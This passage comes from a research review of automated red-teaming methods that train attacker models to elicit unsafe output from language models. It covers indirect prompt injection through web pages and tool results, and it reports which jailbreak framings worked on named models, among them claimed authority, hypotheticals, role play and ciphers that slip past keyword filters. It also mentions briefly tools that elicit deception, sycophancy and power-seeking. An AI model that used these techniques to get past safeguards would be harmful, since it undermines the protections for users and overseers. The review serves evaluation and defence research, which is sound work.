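| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Goals, one attack at a time | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Goals, five attacks, overall diversity reward | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| Goals, five attacks, style diversity reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

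Without this training, the attacker had an overall diversity of 0.24 but succeeded only 1% of the time. The full method recovers some of that variety and keeps most of the success. But it rarely elicits the requested behaviour, and adding the diversity reward made this worse. Beutel and colleagues explain that the attacker mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier and ignored the goals, perhaps partly because the success score averaged the goal judge's score and the moderation score. An attack could therefore earn nearly half the maximum by eliciting the wrong violation. Multiplication was meant to close this kind of loophole.

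The problem disappeared in the other experiment, on indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or tool result that the target reads. No general classifier exists for this, so the goal judge alone decided success. The full method met the goal 35% of the time with a style diversity of 0.62, compared with 32% and 0.56 for the version that writes one attack at a time. Results varied a lot between runs in both experiments. For curiosity rewards, the standard deviation of the success rate was 42 percentage points.

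### A diversity term that sometimes ruins training

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia tried to train an attacker that can pursue goals it never saw in training. For each goal, such as getting a model to write malware, a large language model wrote specific examples, possible disguises for the request, and a rubric for judging success. The team combined these into 36,220 training prompts and used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the attacker. The version with the best validation results succeeded on 29% of attempts at unseen goals, up from 21% before training, but its successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model.

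The researchers then added a reward for writing attacks with low similarity to a reference set collected from the untrained Qwen3-8B. With Qwen3-8B as both target and judge, this slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on unseen ones. The successful attacks were also more varied than those of the untrained model. With Gemma-3-12b as target and judge, and three passes through the data instead of one, training collapsed, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the training goals.

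Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse but suggest that more tuning might fix it. They weighted the two rewards equally, and they report a reward of 0.2 for a successful attack in these runs, compared with 1.0 in the main experiments. If 0.2 is correct, the attacker could have gained more from being unusual than from succeeding, though the same figure applies to the setting that worked. They ran each setting only once, so the collapse could also be due to chance.

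Another weakness is that the reference attacks never change, so an attacker could earn the full bonus by repeating one attack that is unlike any of them. Hong and colleagues instead compare a new attack with everything the attacker has written, and Beutel and colleagues compare it with the attacker's earlier attempts at the same goal.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) does not try to maximise its reward. It aims to produce each output with a probability proportional to the reward:

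π(x) = R(x)/Z,

where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs. In the example with two styles, nervous users elicited flattery 80% of the time and boastful users 60%. Proportional sampling would give them shares of 0.8/1.4 = 57% and 0.6/1.4 = 43%, whereas ordinary training with λ = 0.05 gave 98% and 2%.

No one can compute Z for all possible messages, so Lee and colleagues have the attacker learn an estimate of it along with everything else. For each message, training reduces the loss

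[ln Z + ln π(x) − ln R(x)]²,

which is zero for every message only when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. This loss can use messages from any source. About half the time, the algorithm takes one from a store of earlier attacks. Otherwise the attacker writes a new one, often at an altered temperature. Unlike in GRPO, a boastful message that once worked can therefore keep influencing the attacker after it has almost stopped writing in that style.

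Exact proportionality would be inefficient for text. Useless messages vastly outnumber useful ones, so even a tiny reward for each would give them most of the probability. Lee and colleagues therefore sharpen the reward:

R(x) = T(x)^(1/β) × π₀(x)^(1/γ).

T(x) is the judge's toxicity score, a geometric mean over five responses, and π₀(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the message. The constants β and γ set how strongly each factor counts. With β = 1, two equally natural messages with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 get the shares of 57% and 43%. Lee and colleagues use β = 0.1, which raises the score to the tenth power. The ratio becomes (0.8/0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 17.8, so the shares are 95% and 5%. With β = 0.01, the ratio would be about three trillion to one.

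When γ = 1, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, this is the target distribution of KL-penalised training with reward ln T(x) and λ = β. They note that, for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to a known form of reinforcement learning that rewards entropy. The method therefore still turns differences in reward into exponential differences in probability. Its advantages come from using the logarithm of the score, so that ratios between scores matter instead of differences, and from learning from old attacks.

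The naturalness factor can itself narrow the range of attacks. Lee and colleagues show two grammatical attacks that both have nearly perfect toxicity scores but have log-probabilities of −83 and −26 under the ordinary model. A perfectly trained attacker would write the second more than 10²⁴ times as often as the first.

They reduce this sensitivity with a second stage. They collect all the first-stage attacks that score above 0.7 for toxicity and pass a lenient test of naturalness, then train the original attacker to imitate them all equally. Differences in reward above the threshold no longer matter, but an attack that always scores 0.6 would be excluded.

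The second stage made a large difference on targets with safety training. Against Gemma-2b, it raised the share of attacks that worked from 12% to 85%. When Lee and colleagues varied β between 0.01 and 1, the first stage alone lost either variety or success, while the two stages together kept both. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, reached 98% on Gemma-2b, but its prompts were almost identical to one another. Those prompts never worked on nine of ten other models, while the two-stage attacker's prompts succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time, depending on the model.

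The method still depends on the judge. When Lee and colleagues trained against Llama 2-chat 7B with an older hate-speech classifier, the attacker found requests that the target plainly refused, but the classifier scored those refusals at about 0.9. Llama Guard scored the same refusals at about 0.01.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) reports that noisy rewards like these accelerate mode collapse, and that estimating Z makes training unstable. Its remedy is to compare messages in pairs. For two messages a and b, the goal becomes

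ln π(a) − ln π(b) = ln R(a) − ln R(b),

in which Z cancels. The method also limits the influence of noisy rewards and adds a safeguard against gibberish, and it reports better success and variety in several settings.

### An archive inside the training loop

GFlowNets have no notion of which differences between attacks matter. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, supply one by adding a MAP-Elites archive to GFlowNet training. Their method, QDRT, uses a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells, and four attackers based on GPT-2. Training works as follows:

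1. Each attacker is responsible for two or three styles. It draws one of them and a risk category, and writes an attack to match.
2. The target responds. Judges estimate the probability that the response is unsafe, that it belongs to the requested category, and that the attack has the requested style. The reward is the product of the three.
3. The algorithm stores the attack in the cell that the judges consider most likely, even if this isn't the cell that the attacker was aiming for. Each cell holds several attacks, and once it is full, a new one has to beat the least toxic.
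4. In about half the training steps, an attacker learns from a stored attack in one of its own cells instead of a new one.
5. Every 400 steps, the algorithm reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it already produces most often.

Suppose an attacker has to use role play to elicit advice on fraud. The response is unsafe with probability 0.9 and concerns fraud with probability 0.9. If the attack is role play with probability 0.9, the reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. If the attack is a hypothetical question with a 0.1 probability of being role play, the reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08. Reusing one effective trick therefore brings little reward in the columns for other attack styles.

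Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their method on three small target models. Training several attackers without an archive beat a single GFlowNet. Adding the archive improved coverage and QD-score, and rewarding attacks for matching the requested category and style improved them further. The complete method, which also reassigns styles according to what each attacker does well, had the best results.

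The main experiment used larger targets. The last column below is the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells, which gives the average toxicity of the elites. Each entry lists the GFlowNet result, then the QDRT result.

| Target | QD-score | Coverage | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2 → 102.2 | 74% → 96% | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 → 93.9 | 75% → 98% | 0.67 → 0.62 |
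| Qwen2.5 7B | 101.3 → 130.2 | 80% → 98% | 0.82 → 0.86 |

Wang and colleagues claim gains of 25.97% in QD-score and 27.63% in coverage, which match the average relative improvements in this table. Coverage rose by about 21 percentage points in absolute terms. Nearly all of the QD-score gain comes from filling more cells, because the average elite is about as toxic as before.

QDRT also had an advantage in this comparison because only its rewards depended on the grid. Knowing the categories may account for much of the gain in coverage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned another attacker to write examples for requested cells, without reinforcement learning. It covered 75%, 83% and 82% of the grid on the three targets, slightly more than the GFlowNet on each. Its QD-scores were lower on two targets and about the same on the third, so reinforcement learning seems to have contributed more to toxicity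 than to coverage.

An attacker rewarded by a style judge may learn that judge's mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore relabelled the styles with a newer model not used in training. QDRT's QD-score was still 25% to 34% higher than the GFlowNet's. Wang and colleagues kept the original toxicity scores, so the result supports the style labels but not the judgement of harm. The reward also doesn't encourage variety within a cell, so an attacker can still repeat itself there.

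### Penalising attacks already found

Another approach trains attackers one after another and makes each avoid what the earlier ones do. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) use it in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* to train models that write prompts to elicit a described behaviour. After supervised and preference training, they use an objective based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to find further strategies.

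Frank–Wolfe is a general optimisation method that builds its solution as a mixture and adds one component at a time. Let q(x) be the probability that the current mixture of attackers writes message x. If the aim is high reward plus λ times the entropy of the mixture, the next attacker should maximise the average of

R(x) − λ ln q(x).

The second term is a bonus for messages that the mixture rarely writes. Suppose the first attacker has collapsed to writing as a nervous user 99.9% of the time. With λ = 0.05, the nervous style still scores 0.80 for the next attacker, but the boastful style scores 0.60 − 0.05 × ln 0.001 ≈ 0.95. The second attacker therefore learns the boastful style, and the mixture keeps both. If the two styles then have equal shares, their bonuses are equal, and the next attacker goes back to the nervous style.

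This procedure can recover a style that a single attacker has stopped using, but λ still determines that style's share of the ideal mixture. For this simple objective, the ideal shares are again 98% and 2%. Li and colleagues report success on 100% of a subset of AdvBench and a hallucination rate of 85%. They describe the prompts as varied and easy for people to interpret, but these two figures measure only success.

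*Active Attacks* (2025) changes the target instead of the reward. The researchers periodically fine-tune the target to resist the attacks found so far. Those attacks then stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find different ones. The method can be added to GFlowNets, REINFORCE or PPO, the algorithm that Hong and colleagues used. The paper reports more than a 400-fold relative gain in cross-attack success, which presumably means success against a target trained on another method's attacks. For a gain that large, the baseline must have succeeded less than 0.25% of the time, so the ratio alone doesn't show how often the new attacks work.

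A changing target doesn't guarantee varied attacks. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the attackers narrowed although their targets kept learning, and in Tava's runs a learning target seemed only to delay the loss of variety. Fine-tuning that blocks a whole framing would force the attacker to change more than blocking a few phrasings would. Successes also become rarer as the target improves, and Lee and colleagues saw their first-stage GFlowNet fail when successes were rare. To map the original model, researchers would have to retest the later attacks on it, because fine-tuning may have created weaknesses that the original never had.

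### Variety, access and cost

The methods differ most in the kind of variety they encourage.

| Method | What it varies | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity rewards | Wording and meaning | Comparing each attack with all earlier ones |
| Beutel and colleagues | Requested behaviour, then style | A judge question for each goal and several attacks per goal |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Distance from the untrained model's attacks | A set of reference attacks |
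| GFlowNet with a second stage | Any attacks that score well | Several responses per attack and a short retraining |
| QDRT | Risk category and style | A style judge and several attackers |
| Frank–Wolfe | Strategy for a given behaviour | Another round of training for each new component |
| *Active Attacks* | Whatever the target does not yet resist | Repeated fine-tuning of the target |

A developer who wants to know which topics and users elicit flattery would get the most direct answer from QDRT, because its archive already maps them. Curiosity rewards might produce many differently worded messages that all come from the same kind of user. Frank–Wolfe or *Active Attacks* would be more useful if the developer doesn't know the relevant styles in advance, since neither needs a list of them.

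Most of these methods need only the target's text responses, which an outside researcher can get through an ordinary interface. The Frank–Wolfe penalty depends on the attackers' own probabilities, so it requires no further access to the target. *Active Attacks* requires fine-tuning the target, which limits outsiders to open models and models whose providers offer fine-tuning.

The clearest comparison on an equal budget is between QDRT, GFlowNets and REINFORCE. Wang and colleagues ran each five times, with the same number of evaluations and training steps. QDRT finished in about 48 hours and the other two in about 112, only because QDRT's attackers can train in parallel. Rainbow Teaming covered between 40% and 66% of the grid, but this comparison is less even because Rainbow Teaming started from a raw set of harmful requests, while the trained attackers started from a version of that set that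 another attack method had already improved.

Lee and colleagues did not give each method the same training time. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, their two-stage method did better than curiosity rewards and REINFORCE with less training time, about 44 hours in total compared with 103 and 127. Beutel and colleagues tested every method on ten attacks per goal, but during training their full method generated five attacks per goal and the simpler versions only one.

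Results from different papers are hard to rank even when the comparisons within each paper are fair. Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 as the attacker and found that curiosity rewards elicited no toxic responses from two safety-trained models. Beutel and colleagues used a much larger attacker and a different judge, and the same kind of reward succeeded 69% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo.

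## What have maps of eliciting contexts shown about particular models?

Most archive studies use their archives to compare search methods, but a few also treat the archive as a finding about the target. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claims of this kind in *Manifold of Failure*, arguing that a language model's weaknesses form connected regions, which they call attraction basins, and that these regions have a different shape in each model.

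### A map of indirect requests and claimed authority

The grid has 25 columns and 25 rows, or 625 cells. The horizontal axis measures how indirect a request is, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical scenario. The vertical axis measures how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an administrator or expert. GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes.

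The search used MAP-Elites, with 100 starting prompts and 15,000 iterations per target. Half of the mutations shifted a prompt along one of the two axes. The others paraphrased the prompt, replaced names or nouns, added an adversarial string, or combined it with a second prompt.

Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each response for ten kinds of harm, including violence, fraud and misinformation. For each kind, a judge gave a yes-or-no vote and a confidence score. Munshi and colleagues combined these into a number between 0 and 1 and took the highest of the ten as the fitness, which they call alignment deviation. They count a cell as vulnerable if its elite scores above 0.5. The share of the whole grid given in the table is calculated from their counts.

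| Target | Filled cells | Vulnerable cells | Share of filled cells | Share of whole grid | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 59% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 23% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Llama-3-8B fails almost everywhere the search reached. The weak cells of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cluster where requests are direct and the writer claims little or moderate authority, and where the writer claims maximum authority. The map of GPT-5-Mini is nearly flat. Munshi and colleagues conclude that Llama-3-8B has shallow safety training, that GPT-OSS-20B has weaknesses a developer could patch, and that GPT-5-Mini has a qualitatively stronger form of alignment.

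The grid has no axis for topic, so its fine structure is hard to interpret. One cell may hold a request about fraud and the next a request about violence. On GPT-OSS-20B, small changes in position often flip the model between safe and unsafe behaviour. Munshi and colleagues take this as a sign of a rough, fragmented landscape, but a change of topic between neighbouring cells could produce the same pattern.

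### What the empty cells mean

None of the checks from here on comes from Munshi and colleagues, unless the text says so, but they all use published figures.

The search on GPT-5-Mini filled twice as many cells as the search on GPT-OSS-20B, even though a prompt's place on this grid depends only on its text and the three searches apparently shared the same starting prompts, mutator and scorer. The gap was even larger for random prompts, which with the same budget filled 33 cells on Llama-3-8B and 31 on GPT-5-Mini, but only 5 on GPT-OSS-20B. Random prompts are chosen without using the target's responses, so the target must affect which prompts the archive accepts.

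A likely reason is the "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05 in the paper's list of settings, which seems to keep a prompt out of an empty cell unless the response scores at least 0.05. If so, a cell where GPT-OSS-20B always behaved perfectly would stay empty, and the share of vulnerable cells would leave out much of the model's good behaviour. If the search on GPT-OSS-20B really reached as many cells as the one on GPT-5-Mini, the vulnerable share would be 146/452, or 32%, about half the reported figure. The threshold would also make coverage on this map depend partly on fitness, which it normally does not.

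### How the map compares with other attack methods

Munshi and colleagues ran four other methods with the same budget of 15,000 queries and placed the resulting prompts on the same grid. The methods were random sampling; PAIR; GCG, which optimises a string of text to add to a request; and TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewrites. The last three are designed to find successful attacks, not varied ones, so low coverage is expected. PAIR nevertheless covered more of the grid than MAP-Elites on GPT-OSS-20B, which weakens the abstract's claim that no existing attack method can provide such a map.

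At least one baseline figure must be wrong. GCG covered 7.2% of the grid on Llama-3-8B, or 45 cells, but the same table lists 173 vulnerable cells for it. Only filled cells can be vulnerable, so there can't be more than 45. The 173 may be a count of prompts instead of cells. Random sampling's coverage on GPT-5-Mini also differs between two tables, at 9.01% in one and 4.96% in the other.

Munshi and colleagues also tested the fitness score and the archive search separately. When they replaced alignment deviation with an ordinary toxicity classifier, coverage hardly changed, but the number of vulnerable cells fell from 370 to 288 on Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 on GPT-OSS-20B. They explain that toxicity classifiers miss harm expressed in a neutral tone, such as misinformation, so the search kept weaker prompts in those cells. When they kept the original score but replaced the archive search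 with random prompts, 30 of the 33 filled cells on Llama-3-8B were vulnerable, or 91%, close to the 94% from MAP-Elites. Random prompts were therefore enough to show that failures are common on this model, though it was the archive search that showed how widely they extend.

### Why does GPT-5-Mini stop at exactly 0.50?

Every method, including MAP-Elites, reached a maximum score of 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini. GCG also stopped at 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B, where MAP-Elites reached 1.00. The repeated 0.50 suggests a limit in the scoring. A very safe model could plausibly hold all attacks to a low score, but their maxima should then differ slightly, such as 0.38 for one attack and 0.46 for another.

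The published settings give equal weight to the judges' votes and the average of their probabilities. For one kind of harm, the score is then presumably

s = 0.5v + 0.5p,

where v is the share of judges who vote "unsafe" and p is the average confidence score. At least two situations give exactly 0.50:

| Situation | v | p | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges vote "unsafe" with full confidence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
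| One judge votes "unsafe" with full confidence, the other sees no harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Both judges vote "safe" and report full confidence in that verdict | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last row assumes that the judges sometimes report their confidence in their verdict instead of the probability of harm, which the formula needs. A perfect refusal would then score 0.50. The mean of 0.47 on GPT-5-Mini would correspond to an average confidence of 0.94 that the responses were safe, and MAP-Elites would fill the archive with the refusals the judges were most confident about.

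*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a new, smaller search on GPT-5-Mini, with GPT-4.1 as the only judge, in which the highest score was again exactly 0.5. This result counts against the second row of the table, because a single judge cannot split the vote. But the new search used the MAP-Elites program from the first study, so it would have repeated any fault in the scoring.

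If the explanation in the last row is right and confident "safe" verdicts usually scored 0.50, GPT-OSS-20B should have few scores near zero. But Munshi and colleagues describe deep valleys in its map. The judges may have interpreted the confidence question inconsistently across responses. Scoring a few dozen obvious refusals would show whether a refusal can score as high as 0.50.

The finding of zero vulnerable cells on GPT-5-Mini depends heavily on the threshold for a vulnerable cell, which equals the maximum score of 0.50. Because the mean score is 0.47, at least 71% of the filled cells must score 0.40 or more, so lowering the threshold to 0.40 would change most of the map from safe to vulnerable. In the smaller search, Bhatt and colleagues used a threshold of 0.30, and 7 of the 14 filled cells counted as unsafe.

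### Five more models on a smaller budget

Munshi and colleagues also mapped five other models with 3,000 queries each and repeated every search three times. The table gives means and standard deviations. The last column is the average number of vulnerable cells divided by the average number of filled cells.

| Target | Coverage | Vulnerable cells | Share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 27.9% ± 12.8 | 146 ± 77.1 | 84% |
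| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3% ± 15.0 | 128 ± 84.1 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% ± 0.7 | 95 ± 1.7 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2% ± 0.9 | 85 ± 1.2 | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.6% ± 7.7 | 71 ± 36.6 | 61% |

The average highest score was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all five models, so a search for only the worst case would hardly distinguish them. The maps do suggest differences, but most of the ranking is uncertain, and a developer who ran each search once could easily get a different order. Mistral Large 3 has 18 more vulnerable cells than Llama 4 Maverick, but the standard deviation between runs on the same model is about 80. Haiku 3.5, the oldest of the Claude models, has the fewest vulnerable cells, but the search also filled the fewest cells on it and the runs varied widely. Among neighbours in the table, only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by clearly more than the spread between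 runs.

Munshi and colleagues also report that some failures are universal, because 28 cells were vulnerable on all five models. This is far more overlap than five unrelated maps would have. The models don't necessarily share 28 weaknesses, though, because a cell specifies only how indirect the request is and how much authority the writer claims. The elite prompt in the same cell may ask about malware for one model and self-harm for another. If the searches shared a mutator and starting prompts, they would also tend to reach the same parts of the grid on any target.

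The counts behind this claim are also inconsistent. The table lists 193 cells in which at least one model failed, but its caption says that no model failed in 296 of the 625 cells, which would leave 329 with at least one failure.

### Do models recognise thresholds of authority?

All three main maps have horizontal bands, narrow ranges of claimed authority where the score changes abruptly. On Llama-3-8B, for example, thin bands of safer behaviour run across the map at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Munshi and colleagues infer that models have discrete thresholds at which they recognise authority and change how readily they comply.

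The bands could also come from the model that scores prompts to place them on the grid. Language models asked for a number between 0 and 1 may well give round ones more often. Each row is 0.04 wide, so if the scorer used only multiples of 0.05, no prompt would land in the rows that start at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76. The last three are right beside the safe channels on Llama-3-8B. If the scorer rounded most of the time but not always, those rows would receive few prompts and so be less likely to get a strong one, which would make them look safer.

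The published coordinates of twelve cells that failed on all five further models fit this account, since multiples of 0.05 would produce every one of them. This is weak evidence, because such multiples can produce all but 4 of the 25 rows. The scorer also can't have rounded every time, because multiples of 0.05 could fill at most 441 cells and the search on GPT-5-Mini filled 452. Rounding should leave vertical gaps as well, but Munshi and colleagues describe only horizontal bands. A histogram of the scorer's raw numbers would probably settle the question.

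### Can a defence remove the weak regions?

Munshi and colleagues claim that their basins survive any defence that rewrites prompts smoothly before they reach the model. The argument comes from Bhatt and colleagues, who are largely the same researchers. Let f(x) be the alignment deviation of prompt x and τ the threshold for an unsafe response. A defence D rewrites x as D(x). The argument assumes that D leaves safe prompts unchanged and that it is continuous, so that similar prompts receive similar rewrites.

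Consider a prompt z on the edge of the safe region, where f(z) = τ. Safe prompts lie as close to z as you like, and D leaves all of them unchanged. Because D is continuous, it must leave z unchanged too. For another prompt x at distance d from z, the argument continues as follows:

1. Let K be the largest factor by which D stretches the distance between two prompts. Then D(x) is at most Kd from z.
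2. The distance between x and D(x) is therefore at most d + Kd, or (K + 1)d.
3. Let ℓ be the most that the score changes per unit of distance when D moves a prompt. Then the defence lowers the score of x by at most ℓ(K + 1)d.

If the score rises from the edge more steeply than ℓ(K + 1) per unit of distance, the defence can't bring it down fast enough, and some prompts stay unsafe. A second bound uses L, the steepest rate at which the score changes anywhere on the map:

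f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LKd.

Bhatt and colleagues state that these results don't cover further training, filters on the model's responses, or defences that block a prompt outright. A developer who accepts the theorem can therefore still hope to remove a weak region by one of these methods.

Munshi and colleagues tested three defences on Llama-3-8B: a filter for unusual text, a paraphraser, and a rewriter that follows written principles. They report that the second bound held without a single violation. At their own estimates of L and K, nothing could have violated it. L is 6.75, and K is 13.14 for the rewriter, the lowest of the three. For a prompt just one cell from the edge, at a distance of 0.04, the bound is

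0.5 − 6.75 × 13.14 × 0.04 ≈ −3.05.

Scores are never negative, so every possible result satisfies this bound. The other two defences have higher values of K, which push the bound further below zero.

The condition for persistence doesn't help much either. Munshi and colleagues write it as G > ℓ(K + 1). They define G as the basin's height above the threshold and estimate it at 0.375, but in the original theorem G is a slope. If G is a height, the condition guarantees persistence only within a distance of 1 from the edge. Even there, the rewriter's ℓ must be below 0.375/14.14, or about 0.027. Moving a prompt between opposite corners of the map could then change its score by at most 0.04, so the guarantee would apply only to a defence that barely affects the score.

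Slopes give a similar result. For the same map of Llama-3-8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimate a slope of about 5, and an ℓ of about 1 for an imaginary defence with K = 1. The condition holds for that defence because the slope is greater than ℓ(K + 1), which is about 2. If ℓ were also about 1 for the rewriter, ℓ(K + 1) would be about 14, and the condition would fail.

The measurements are more informative than the theorem. The table's last column gives the share of the 370 originally vulnerable cells that stayed vulnerable. The cell counts are calculated from the published percentages.

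| Defence | Filled cells | Vulnerable share of filled cells | Vulnerable cells | Stayed vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 394 | 93.9% | 370 | |
| Filter for unusual text | 329 | 94.2% | 310 | 76.5% |
| Paraphraser | 318 | 89.0% | 283 | 70.0% |
| Rewriter | 117 | 91.5% | 107 | 27.3% |

With the rewriter, the number of vulnerable cells fell by 71%, but far fewer cells were filled, so the share of filled cells that were vulnerable fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Munshi and colleagues emphasise this share and say that the basins contract modestly. Some of the previously vulnerable cells dropped below the threshold and others became empty, but an empty cell doesn't show that the defended model is safe there. Attacks with scores near 1.0 remained under all three defences, so the experiment shows, without the theorem, that none of the three is sufficient.

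Bhatt and colleagues later tested the theorem on a new map of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Evaluating 400 prompts took about 5,200 calls to OpenAI's models and cost about $15. The search filled 82 cells, of which 66 were unsafe. The first "defence" left every prompt unchanged, so all 66 were certain to stay unsafe, as the theorem predicted. Six other defences moved each unsafe cell up to a fixed number of steps across the grid. 55 cells stayed unsafe when the limit was one step, 29 when it was three, and none when it was eight. The theorem made no useful prediction for these six defences because its condition did not hold.

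They then designed a defence for which the condition did hold, one that moves prompts almost parallel to the lines of equal score. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. This agrees with the theorem, but nobody would deploy a defence designed to leave the score nearly unchanged. All of these defences were also only calculations on the finished grid, and none of them rewrote a real prompt.

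### Different weak points under the same search

Mitra's archive of attack strategies and encodings supports the more modest claim that models differ in the kinds of attack they resist. The search used at most 900 prompts for each of four models. The table shows how the refusal-phrase judge scored the best attack with each main strategy. "Ambiguous" means a fitness of 0.4, and "works" means at least 0.8.

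| Target | Direct | Role play | Authority | Hypothetical | Multi-turn | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | refused | refused | ambiguous | works | works | ambiguous |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | works | ambiguous | refused | ambiguous | works | ambiguous |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ambiguous | ambiguous | ambiguous | ambiguous | ambiguous | ambiguous |
| Devstral-small-2 | works | works | works | works | works | works |

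GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash have the same highest fitness, 0.8, so that score alone would make them look equally vulnerable. The archive shows that hypothetical framing works on one and direct attacks on the other. For both models, the successful attacks also disguised the text, such as with a letter cipher. Mitra suggests that the disguise gets past keyword filters while the framing gets past intent filters, which would explain why encoding alone gave only ambiguous results on most models. This is a guess, because the experiment doesn't observe any filters.

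Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training, is a useful control. Every strategy worked on it, so when another model refuses, the cause is probably that model and not a broken template. The comparison of the other three models is less reliable, because the judge's errors could account for some of the differences and some rows of the archive have few entries. For example, attacks that claim authority occupied only about three of the 36 filled cells (9%). The "multi-turn" attacks only imitate a longer conversation, since the program sends the target a single message.

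The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the hardest to interpret. Mitra's full paper describes the model's responses as uniformly ambiguous, while a workshop abstract calls the result "robust refusal across all strategies". The full paper's description fits the scoring better, because a clear refusal would have scored 0. Mitra reads the responses as soft refusals, in which the model acknowledges the scenario but steers away from it. The judge cannot confirm this reading because it only checks for set phrases.

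Uniform scores also stall the search, because an attack that scores 0.4 can't replace an elite with the same score. Mitra points out that this leaves the search without direction, and does not claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would resist a larger search. The flat map of GPT-5-Mini raises the same problem, because a search with no score differences to guide it can produce a flat map even if the target has weaknesses elsewhere.

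The two studies also disagree about authority. Munshi and colleagues consider it a critical factor in all three of their main models, while Mitra found that claims of authority survived in the archive less often than any other strategy. The studies used different models and judges, and one varied the degree of authority while the other used fixed templates. Developers should therefore be cautious about applying either result to a new model.

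### Maps of other kinds of failure

Agents that use tools can do harm through their actions as well as their answers. *T-MAP* (2026) maps attacks on such agents in five environments and sorts them by risk category and attack style, with 64 elites in the final archive. It distinguishes attacks in which the agent completes the harmful task from weak successes, in which the agent completes only part of it. One comparison method's archive looked broad but consisted mostly of weak successes, whereas the full method filled many cells with completed attacks. A map that recorded only whether the agent refused would have hidden this difference. *T-MAP* also cautions that coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity, and separately measures how much the attacks differ in wording, meaning and the actions they cause.

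MADRID, the football archive from Samvelyan's thesis, has an advantage over all of these maps because the game supplies the score, so no language model has to judge the result. The archive is organised by the position of the ball and by the reference program that TiZero is compared with. Different reference programs can reveal different weaknesses, but the search will miss any position that all of them play as badly as TiZero does.

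Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021) took a similar approach to robots in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios in Shared Autonomy*. They varied the surroundings and a person's simulated behaviour to find a range of situations in which a robot arm fails to help the person reach an object. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, mapped what a language model can and cannot do. One model generated tasks for another and kept an archive of those that differed in an interesting way from earlier ones. Unlike a fixed grid, this archive can include kinds of task that no one listed in advance, but only those the first model can generate.

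Some tools, including Anthropic's Petri and Bloom, produce varied contexts for eliciting behaviours such as deception and sycophancy without keeping an archive of elites. Petri takes written seed instructions and has an auditor model act out each one with the target, playing the user and simulating tools. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour and writes many scenarios that might elicit it. Either could supply the starting prompts for an archive search. On its own, neither tool records which combinations of features remain untested, because neither has cells to fill.

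A limited search of preprints in October 2026 found no published archive-based map of deception, sycophancy or power-seeking in a language model, so the flattery grid still has no real counterpart. The closest work, *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026), uses MAP-Elites to write system prompts for scenarios that include power-seeking and deception. None of the maps of harmful answers described here covers a model released since mid-2026.

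## How far can such a map be trusted?

Some faults in the published maps, such as counts that don't add up, would disappear in a more careful study. Others come from the search method, which keeps the best of many uncertain results and so also keeps lucky measurements and any mistakes its judge or classifier makes. The resulting errors in the map can be large even when each measurement is fairly good.

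### Lucky elites

Suppose the attacker writes 20 contexts for one cell of the flattery grid, each of which elicits flattery 10% of the time, and the search tries each context once. The probability that at least one appears to work is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The archive will then probably hold a context with a recorded fitness of 1, even though the target would respond honestly to it nine times out of ten. The target did flatter the user once, but it is a mistake to treat that one success as the context's elicitation rate.

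Testing each context on 20 responses reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The best of the same 20 contexts will show a rate of about 0.24 on average, because the search picks the one with the luckiest sample, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

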